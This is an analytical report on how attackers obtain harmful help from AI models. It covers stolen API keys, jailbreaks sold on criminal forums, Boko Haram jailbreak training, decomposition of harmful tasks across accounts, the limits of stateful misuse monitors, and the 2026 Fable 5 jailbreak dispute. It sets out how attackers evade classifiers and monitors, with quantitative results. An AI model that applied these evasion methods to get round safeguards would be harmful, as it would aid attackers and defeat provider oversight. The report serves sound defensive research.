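With a stolen key, an attacker can use a model at the victim's expense and under the victim's name, and any ban falls on the victim. An account with a long, ordinary history may also attract less suspicion than a new one. The stolen key does not make the model any more likely to help.

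In principle, a stolen key could also weaken the safeguards if it belonged to an organisation that Anthropic had exempted from its live classifiers. Anthropic reports that criminal groups have sought special access of this kind, attacking AI suppliers, evaluators and trusted-access programmes in search of restricted models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried to reach an unreleased version of Claude by attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, but failed.

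### Jailbreaks on Russian-language forums

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, state that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Their source is probably research that the security company Cato Networks (2026) published two weeks earlier about a person calling himself Trim. In March 2026, on a Russian-language crime forum, Trim posted a guide to six ways of getting past Claude Opus's safeguards. He said he had tested the methods in practice.

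By 21 June, Trim was selling a hacking tool with the jailbreaks built in. He said he had bought a Claude key from an unofficial reseller for $4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*. At that price, an attacker could replace two dozen banned keys for under $100.

The case is good evidence that criminals share jailbreaks and think they can sell them. It is weaker evidence that buyers have used them to break into anything, because Trim had an obvious reason to exaggerate and Cato, which sells protection against such attacks, also benefits from the attention. The post was written in Russian, but that does not establish where its writer lives.

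Other sellers make similar offers. One day after Claude Fable 5 became public, a Russian-language forum user claimed to have extracted and bypassed its system prompt, according to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026). Even if the claim was true, bypassing the system prompt would not necessarily defeat the model's training or its separate safety classifiers.

An attacker can also buy a model that is already jailbroken. Cybersecurity Help's *Cybercriminals weaponize jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that criminals offered "uncensored" tools on another forum, one of which allegedly ran on xAI's Grok with added instructions to produce harmful content. The buyer needs no skill at jailbreaking, but depends on a seller whose access xAI can cut off. A provider can't cut off access in this way when the tool runs on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

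### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, trains members to jailbreak models. These reports come from a University of Cambridge study by Antonia Juelich, who held 57 interviews with 27 former members. She writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026).

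HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* cites former members who described training by foreign jihadists between 2023 and 2025. The trainers brought laptops and taught commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. One session had about 30 to 50 participants. In Chow (2026), *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, a former commander describes a similar workshop where dozens of people sat around a large screen, with software on their laptops to hide their location.

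Both main factions set up specialist units to question the models and pass answers to commanders. The units had accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When a model refused, trained users tried to work around the refusal or asked the foreign trainers for help. If a platform blocked an account, they moved to another. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and had to send their questions up the chain of command.

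Former members said AI had led to more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich did not measure these gains or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Some requests were for general information with many legitimate uses. ADF Magazine quotes her conclusion that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards", which is a narrower claim than that safeguards did not work. She did not test whether the same methods would work today.

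Interviews have weaknesses as evidence of a jailbreak, since they cannot establish exactly what somebody typed or what the model answered, and a former fighter may misremember or exaggerate. But they give the attackers' side, which a company's records cannot. They also describe how a group persists by pooling its methods and accounts and consulting outside experts, which an attack on a single chat window leaves out.

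Some harmful help may need little or no jailbreaking. Juelich cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got workable attack plans from four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. They tested current services, so their results are better evidence about today's safeguards than memories of models from 2023 or 2024.

### How often attackers needed a jailbreak

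Nobody has published a count of how many attackers used a jailbreak, a pretext or a plain request. In the closest study, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 actions and classified the hacking technique in each, but did not report how many accounts had used each of the three approaches.

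Their results do suggest why many attackers might not have needed one. The most common technique, used by 69% of the accounts, was developing tools such as malware. Much of that work is ordinary programming, and a request for one component may not reveal what the finished program is for. Only 6.5% used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a network, where the purpose is harder to disguise.

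Individual cases give more detail about how attackers got help:

| Case | Access to the model | How they dealt with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Several accounts, later banned | False identity and split tasks |
| Mexican government breaches | Accounts, later banned | Persistence and, reportedly, a false pretext |
| French-speaking activist | Stolen keys | Not described |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Accounts and stolen keys | Not described |
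| Trim | Resold key, reportedly $4 | Six jailbreak methods |
| Boko Haram | Subscriptions on several platforms | Jailbreak training, outside help and new accounts |

The answer depends partly on what counts as a jailbreak. GTG-1002 used a false identity to prompt Claude past its safeguards, which qualifies under a broad definition. But this had little in common with an optimised suffix or a message in code, since lying about one's employer takes no knowledge of how language models work. Only the last two cases clearly involved people teaching or selling jailbreaks as a technique.

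An influence operation in the Central African Republic shows how much an attacker can achieve by rewording requests. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking user had Claude score the staff of a radio station partly on their politics. When Claude objected, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have exposed them to action by the security forces. Claude refused outright, and the user switched to stories with anonymous sources. The refusal did not end the operation, but it kept Claude from helping with the most dangerous part.

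Misuse of open-weight models is the hardest kind to count. Someone who runs one at home can cheaply remove its trained refusal, and no provider keeps a record. The attackers in Anthropic's cases often went to some trouble to use Claude, even stealing keys for it, which suggests they thought it was better than the free alternatives. Attackers who were satisfied with a free model would not appear in Anthropic's records.

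### Companies report the misuse they caught

A case appears in a threat report only if the company detects it, investigates it in enough detail to describe it, and decides to publish it. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because Anthropic knew enough about them to classify their techniques. Anthropic says the cases in the September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse".

Detection alone can distort the picture badly. Let $j$ be the true share of attackers who use a recognisable jailbreak, $d_J$ the chance that the company catches one of them, and $d_N$ the chance that it catches any other attacker. The share of jailbreak users among the attackers it catches is

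$$\frac{j\,d_J}{j\,d_J+(1-j)\,d_N}.$$

If half of all attackers use a jailbreak, and the company catches 50% of those and 10% of the rest, jailbreak users will make up $0.25/(0.25+0.05)$, or about 83%, of the known cases. If pretexts and stolen keys hide attackers as well as they seem to, the public record understates how often these methods work without a jailbreak. The record could also understate jailbreak use, because companies have good reason not to publish jailbreaks that others might copy. A report that does not mention a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the attacker did not use one.

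The same problem affects trends and comparisons between models. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of attackers as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos models in the period its September report covers, and credits the models' safeguards with making them much less useful for harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well have deterred attackers, but Anthropic would also have found no activity if an attacker had evaded both the safeguards and the monitoring.

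Outside investigators can fill some of the gaps. Gambit Security brought the Mexican case to Anthropic, and a tip from a group that tracks Russian influence led Anthropic to the Central African operation. Victims can find intrusions without knowing which model the attacker used, and the model's provider can see the requests but often not what happened afterwards. A reliable estimate of how often criminals use jailbreaks would have to combine these records and include attackers the providers did not catch.

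## Harmful tasks split into harmless requests across accounts

The operators of GTG-1002 divided their attacks into small jobs, but they also lied to Claude about who they were. Some attackers may not need to lie. If honest users also ask for each part of a harmful task, an attacker can request the parts openly, perhaps from different accounts, and combine the answers where the provider cannot see. Researchers call this decomposition, and it is not a jailbreak in the usual sense because no safeguard has failed. The model was right to answer each request and should continue to answer such requests from other users.

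Better refusal training therefore does little against decomposition, and a better classifier does not help much either if it checks one request at a time. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents 253 harmful tasks that researchers designed to split into harmless-looking parts. Given each part separately, three safety classifiers labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. Because the researchers designed the tasks to split well, this figure does not show how many real crimes could be split the same way.

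### Forbidden knowledge from permitted answers

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued that no filter on individual answers can guarantee safety, because a user who knows how the parts of a forbidden text fit together can get each part in a separate conversation. They wanted developers to manage the risk as a computer security problem, by controlling access and monitoring what users do.

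*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a threat model. It defines a security adversary as one who wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, and most jailbreak tests measure whether the model does so. An inferential adversary wants to learn something, even if no single answer contains it.

To measure what such an attacker learns, they used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model played the attacker. It put harmless-looking questions to a larger model, then used the replies to answer the original question. If $p_0$ is the probability the attacker gave to the correct answer beforehand, and $p_1$ is the probability afterwards, the leakage is

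$$p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

A rise in the attacker's confidence from 10% to 90% scores about 1.98, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only about 0.02, because an attacker who is 0.9% sure still does not know the answer.

A classifier screened all of the larger model's inputs and outputs. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for a well-known jailbreak that repeatedly rewrites its prompt. Decomposition also triggered the classifier less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. With the same attacker, the difference on chemistry questions was not statistically significant.

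Glukhov and colleagues also proved that limiting leakage makes a model less useful. Suppose a provider wants 100 answers together to leak no more than the most revealing single answer could. If leaks add up, each answer can leak at most a hundredth of that amount. Withholding answers at random would guarantee this, but the model would answer only one in 100 requests from honest users and attackers alike. A more selective mechanism might do better, but any mechanism that guarantees a limit on leakage also limits what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with the attacker's.

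### A strong model with safeguards and a weak one without

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an attacker who picks a model at each turn and writes a prompt after reading all the earlier answers. The attacker wins by obtaining an output with some harmful property within a fixed number of turns. A strong model with safeguards can do the difficult but harmless parts of the task, and a weak model that seldom refuses can do the easy but harmful parts.

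One of their tests called for programs with a deliberate security flaw, in 300 combinations of program and flaw. Alone, Llama 2 70B succeeded on at most 3.3% and Claude 3 Opus on none, even when the attacker split the task into parts for the same model. Together they succeeded on 42.7%, the largest gain of any pair. Mistral 7B succeeded on 24.3% alone and 49.7% with Opus. GPT-4 judged the programs, and no security expert confirmed that they worked.

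A developer that tests only its own model can miss this kind of misuse. Its results can also become outdated when another company releases a model that works better in combination with the one tested.

### Questions that require a strong model

These experiments left some doubt about whether the attacker needed to split the task rather than ask for it directly. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the collection that Glukhov and colleagues had drawn from. Strong models also did not refuse the sample tasks from Jones and colleagues.

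Brown and colleagues published their own benchmark in June 2025 and later added results for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of candidate questions. The researchers kept a question only if three strong models that did not refuse it gave the same answer, a Claude model refused it, and weak open-weight models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. The official answers come from agreement between models rather than from experts, so some may be wrong.

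They define uplift as

$$\Delta = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}},$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of questions the attacker gets right with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model gets right alone. The weak model did little better than guessing. These are the shares of biology questions that attackers got right:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Improved decomposition |
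|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition clearly beat the jailbreaks on GPT-5 and o3. On the two Claude models the methods performed about equally, and the differences were too small to mean much with only 50 questions. Better safeguards presumably weaken jailbreaks more than decomposition, because a jailbreak has to extract a forbidden answer. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the partial questions, so its safeguards still hindered decomposition. If the weak model scored 25%, as guessing among four options would, the uplift from GPT-5 was about 26 percentage points.

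When a strong model was willing to answer the original question, asking it in parts gave worse results than asking directly, a loss much like the jailbreak tax.

To measure how easy the attacks were to detect, the researchers paired requests derived from refused questions with requests derived from questions that models readily answer. Guessing which request in a pair came from the refused question would be right 50% of the time. A standard safety classifier rated that request as more suspicious in 71% of pairs for jailbreaks but only 60% for decomposition. Training the classifier on examples of the attacks raised its scores to 89% and 76%.

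### Monitors that remember earlier requests

Stateful monitoring judges a user's requests together over time, so it can find a pattern that no single request contains. In 2025, Brown and colleagues built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's history and has a language model read them together. With a large monitoring model, judging requests together instead of singly raised the chance of rating a harmful user above a harmless one from 71% to 86%. With a smaller model trained for the job, that chance rose only from 76% to 79%.

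A monitor works better when it keeps the most suspicious requests rather than the most recent, because a user can fill a record of recent requests with ordinary questions. Even so, a large number of ordinary questions made false alarms much more common. The test made the monitor's task harder by including harmless users who also asked about parts of sensitive subjects, but easier by assuming that the provider could trace every request to the right user.

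Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also examined when a monitor raises the alarm. They tested 17 monitor configurations on simulated conversations with agents. The best one rated a harmful conversation above a harmless one 96% of the time. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message did so 90% of the time, presumably because many of these conversations include a step that is recognisably harmful by itself. The monitors were much worse at timing their alarms. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless conversations, the best monitor first raised the alarm after the first harmful step but before the task was complete in only about half of the harmful conversations. Most of the mistimed alarms came too early.

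An early alarm stops people who have not yet done anything harmful. Most monitoring models, when judging the agent's actions, also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step and no harm followed.

Attackers can evade a monitor that follows one conversation or account by splitting a task across several. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built such an attack to test defences against it in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). An open-weight model directed copies of GPT-5.2 that were not told the overall purpose. Together they solved up to 40% of a set of hard hacking exercises, none of which the open-weight model could solve alone. An ordinary monitor caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

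Their defence gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all users. Once a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model checks whether the most suspicious ones, taken together, belong to one attack. Few requests reach this stage, so the defence adds hardly any delay for about 99% of traffic.

With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same rate of wrongful refusals caught 55%, so the improvement is modest. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests. The monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations per attack. On a service with a million conversations a day, a 1.47% rate would mean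 about 14,700 wrongful refusals a day, roughly 30 times as many as Anthropic's 2026 classifiers would cause.

Six testers who could see how the monitor worked then attacked it for two months. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt under different user names. An attacker who replaces each banned account may therefore still be detectable.

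### Accounts that nobody can link

Grouping similar requests does not show which answers go to the same person or group, because honest users send similar requests too. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) examines what any monitor could achieve against attackers whose accounts the provider cannot connect.

They imagined an ideal defender with the full history of requests, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of what each request provides. The defender lacks only the knowledge of who will combine the answers. Suppose the attacker tries each part of a task once, and the defender cannot distinguish the attacker's request for a part from honest requests for the same part. To stop the task for certain, the defender must then block everyone who asks for some essential part. To stop it half the time, the defender must block them half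 the time. If $B$ is the number of honest requests the defender is prepared to block, on average, the lowest possible rate of attack success on the least protected task is

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{B}{D}\right),$$

where $D$ is the number of honest requests it would have to block to stop every task, choosing the least popular essential part of each. For the study's 11,393 harmless requests, $D$ is 1,998, or 17.5%. A limit of 1% allows about 114 blocks, so even the ideal defender would leave the attacker with about a 94% chance.

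The theorem also assumes that the listed parts are the only way to complete a task, and that different tasks share no parts. Shared parts would help the defender, because blocking one could stop several attacks.

Accounts with a history can help much more. If honest users keep recognisable accounts and attackers always arrive on new ones, the defender can block newcomers who ask for an essential part. This stops every single-try attack but also blocks about 0.8% of honest requests. The advantage depends on attackers having only one try. In the same favourable case, the calculated attack success rate is 37% with two tries per part and 92% with sixteen.

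A second theorem covers attackers and honest users who both try again after a block. The same trade-off then applies between attack success and the share of honest users who never get an answer. Attackers can also learn from each block which requests get through. If the best version of request $i$ has a chance $r_i$ of getting through, the chance of obtaining every part within $R$ tries each is

$$\prod_i\left[1-(1-r_i)^R\right].$$

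If a task has three parts and each try at a part has a 20% chance of success, the formula gives a 0.8% chance of completing the whole task with one try per part, 71% with ten and 97% with twenty. It assumes that the service treats every try as coming from a new user, which requires a ready supply of new accounts. The defender gains nothing comparable from a block, because a block does not show whether the user was an attacker or honest.

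Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks split into 365 parts. Two commercial models refused every task when asked directly, and an open-weight model with its refusals removed could not complete any of them alone. A policy could wrongly deny at most 1% of harmless requests for the same capabilities as the parts, and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

The ten policies included no defence, an adapted version of the monitor that groups requests across accounts, and *TwinGate* (2026), a monitor designed for traffic that a provider cannot trace to users. Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao worked on *TwinGate* before working on this study. The table shows some of the results for one try per part. Its last row is a reference point because it assumes knowledge that no provider has.

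| Policy | Attack success | Harmless requests for the same capabilities denied |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| *TwinGate* | 100% | 0% |
| Grouping similar requests across accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Judging a running summary of earlier requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Matching requests to known capabilities | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Exact knowledge of capabilities, all accounts together | 0% | 22.3% |
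| Exact knowledge of capabilities, each account separately | 100% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

All ten policies either failed to stop the attacks or broke a limit. On 11 families of tasks not used to develop the defences, every policy that stayed within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed with one try per part, and 100% with two. The grouping monitor blocked nothing because the researchers had set its threshold to keep it within the limits. It performed better in the earlier study but wrongly refused more requests, so the two studies do not conflict.

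Such tests can easily overstate a monitor's accuracy. Several monitors in the study seemed to distinguish the attacker's requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, until the researchers noticed that all the harmless requests happened to begin with the same text. Without that text, the monitors did little better than chance.

The 1% limit is stricter than it looks because it applies only to people who ask for a sensitive capability. If such requests make up one in 1,000, denying 22.3% of them would affect about 0.02% of all traffic, less than the 0.05% that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refuse. A provider worried about biological weapons might accept that, although the denials would fall on a small group with legitimate work. The provider would also need to know exactly what each request provides. On the unfamiliar tasks, a real monitor reduced attack success to 2.5% only by denying 64.7%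 of the harmless requests for the same capabilities.

The study used only synthetic programming tasks and assumed that attackers can keep their accounts completely separate. Real attackers may reuse a payment card or work at hours that help link their accounts. The theorem shows what a provider cannot do without such clues, but does not estimate how often attackers leave them.

### What linking accounts would cost honest users

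Identity checks are the most direct way to tell which accounts belong to the same person. Banks already have to verify their customers, and Brown and colleagues suggested in 2025 that model providers might one day use those rules. A check makes it harder for one person to open 20 accounts, but it does not stop them from using someone else's, as the attackers with stolen keys did. It also excludes honest people without the right documents, and may deter those with good reason to stay anonymous, such as a whistleblower or someone with an abusive partner. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could in principle prove that a person has only one account without revealing their identity, though a stolen credential would still work.

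Charging for new accounts deters attackers only if the fee exceeds what they are willing to pay, as the calculation with bans showed. A fifty-dollar fee would not deter a state-backed group but could exclude students and people in poorer countries. A waiting period before new accounts can make sensitive requests would be fairer to people with little money. But attackers could open accounts in advance, and the wait would delay honest newcomers with urgent problems.

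A monitor that links requests over several weeks must keep a record of them. If a provider deletes its records after a few days, a thief or a government has less to take, but a patient attacker can wait until they are deleted. Keeping only the most suspicious requests reduces the stored data but may not make a leak much less harmful, because those requests are probably also among the most embarrassing or dangerous to reveal. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn against treating their high detection scores as proof that such monitors are ready for real traffic.

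Controlling how people use the answers avoids some of these problems. A provider can run the code its model writes in a restricted environment, or let an agent act only on systems whose owners have given permission. Neither measure requires the provider to know which accounts belong together. But programmers usually need to use the code outside that environment, and no provider can control what people do with an explanation once they have read it.

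Applying these measures only to the most dangerous capabilities would spare most honest users. This seems feasible, because five of the eight scoring methods Sun and colleagues examined distinguished requests for the listed capabilities from ordinary traffic in at least 97% of paired comparisons. However, it would work only for capabilities the provider has thought to list, and it would still burden people who need those capabilities for legitimate work.

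### Open-weight models as an alternative

None of these measures affects someone who runs an open-weight model at home. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an October article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the top eight models on one leaderboard were all closed but that open-weight models trailed by only a few months. It also reports that Anthropic argued in September that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic competes with companies that release open-weight models, but its point about access does not depend on Anthropic's motives.

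Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) say that China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing the capability gap with the United States. Hall (2026) connects the popularity of these models with the limits of safeguards that developers control in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

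Decomposition generally succeeds more often with a better open-weight model, as Jones and colleagues found when they used more capable weak models. But a better open-weight model also raises $r_{\text{weak}}$, which leaves less for the guarded model to add. Newer open-weight models may well be able to complete some of the 91 programming tasks without help, since Sun and colleagues excluded only the tasks that one model with 35 billion parameters could do.

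A guarded service can be worth attacking even when the attacker has an equally good model. Brown and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose own computer runs a model at one token per second while the provider's hardware runs it at 100. A service may also include tools or private data that the attacker lacks. An attacker has little reason to jailbreak a service if an open-weight model can already do the task without the extra speed, tools or data.

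For such tasks, safeguards on closed models mainly delay attackers. A delay of a few months could give software companies enough time to use the newest models to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have comparable models. The same delay would help much less against biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences usually take longer to prepare.

Open-weight models also benefit honest users. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, whom *Media Monitor* cites, thinks the clearest argument for them is preventing a concentration of power. They offer privacy too, because a model running on a person's own computer doesn't send their questions to a provider. Stricter identity checks and longer data retention on closed services would give both honest users and attackers another reason to switch to open-weight models.

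## The jailbreak report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the first time it had restricted a commercial AI model because of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found the jailbreak within days of the model's release. Officials treated the jailbreak as giving access to a cyberweapon. Anthropic and many security experts replied that it produced only routine work that much weaker models could also do.

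### From release to suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safety classifiers passed suspicious requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch.

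Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, use interviews with more than half a dozen people to reconstruct what followed. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) reported an unnamed source's claim that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

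Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls, which limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad.

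The controls barred all foreign nationals from both models unless the government approved. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a limited group. Bove (2026) puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

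### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon did not publish its report. The most detailed independent description comes from Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it revealed them when the researchers asked for ordinary defensive work. The researchers then needed several manual steps to produce scripts that tested the repairs.

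In its account of 30 June, Anthropic added that the model had once written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This may not contradict Moussouris, since a script that tests a repair often tries to trigger the original flaw. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, did not mention exploit code and described only the discovery of a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

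When Anthropic repeated the tests on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic asked to reproduce the exploit did so, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results are good evidence that nobody gained much from what the researchers extracted, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have extracted. If every flaw in a test is easy to find, the test cannot show whether the jailbreak would also work for flaws that are hard to find. Finding out would require trying the technique on flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 can find, and Anthropic did not describe such an experiment.

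Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. No public evidence supports this claim, and it conflicts with the accounts of Anthropic and Moussouris.

### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account, in which officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a way to bypass the safeguards on a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. He added that Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

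Other officials complained mostly about the company's attitude. One source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused a fix. They also say the government knew about the release beforehand and, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), explicitly approved it.

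There is a reasonable argument for acting before the facts were clear, but it supports a short pause while experts checked the report better than it supports controls that lasted 18 days. The warning came from a company with technical expertise and a large financial interest in Anthropic's success, so the company had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Anthropic itself had described the unrestricted model as too dangerous for the public. If the warning was right, every hour the model stayed online could have helped an attacker, whereas the government could reverse a mistaken suspension.

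Officials also had concerns beyond the jailbreak. Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China, though a source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut the company off when asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the administration over military use of its models. The severity of the government's response is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was.

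According to press accounts, officials also wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. The security writer Chris Hughes cites it in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* The proof rules out perfect safeguards, but it does not show that a bypass will be easy to find or will give an attacker anything useful. Those two questions matter more in judging a particular jailbreak.

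### The case against the order

Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one. The company wants officials to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Moussouris objected to calling the technique a jailbreak. Programmers have to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and she considers help with this the most valuable thing a model can do for defence. She had seen export rules cause similar trouble. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between dozens of countries on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, introduced controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report and repair security flaws, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions for them.

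Attackers need some of the same information, which complicates her argument. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, points out that Fable 5 had to find the flaws before it could repair them, so an attacker could use the same process to look for targets. Whether the model helps defenders more than attackers depends on who uses it first and how quickly software owners install repairs.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signatories use such tools in their work, so they are well placed to compare models. But Moussouris says her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their signatures do not confirm her description of it.

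Amazon took no public position. A spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Jassy was reportedly concerned about all leading models, which is hard to reconcile with an order against one developer. An administration official told Axios that other models had not reached Mythos's level of capability.

The order's legal basis was also in doubt. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the government was relying on powers never designed for AI systems that people use over the internet. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, asked whether the government issued this order out of objective security concerns or hostility to Anthropic.

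### The safety margin

A classifier for cybersecurity has to deal with many requests that either a defender or an attacker might make. Anthropic sorts them into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
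| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing repairs, training staff | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The blocks in the last two rows are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. Anthropic calls this buffer the safety margin.

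A simple model illustrates how the buffer works. Suppose the classifier gives every request a suspicion score, and dangerous requests score at least $h$. The classifier blocks anything that scores $\theta$ or more. To get every dangerous request through, a jailbreak has to lower the score of even the least suspicious one by more than

$$h-\theta,$$

which is the width of the margin. If $h$ is 70 and the developer also sets $\theta$ at 70, a disguise that takes off one point is enough for a request that scores exactly 70. If $\theta$ is 40, the disguise has to take off more than 30 points. A weaker disguise that takes off 10 can still get a request through if it would have scored 45, but that request was never dangerous.

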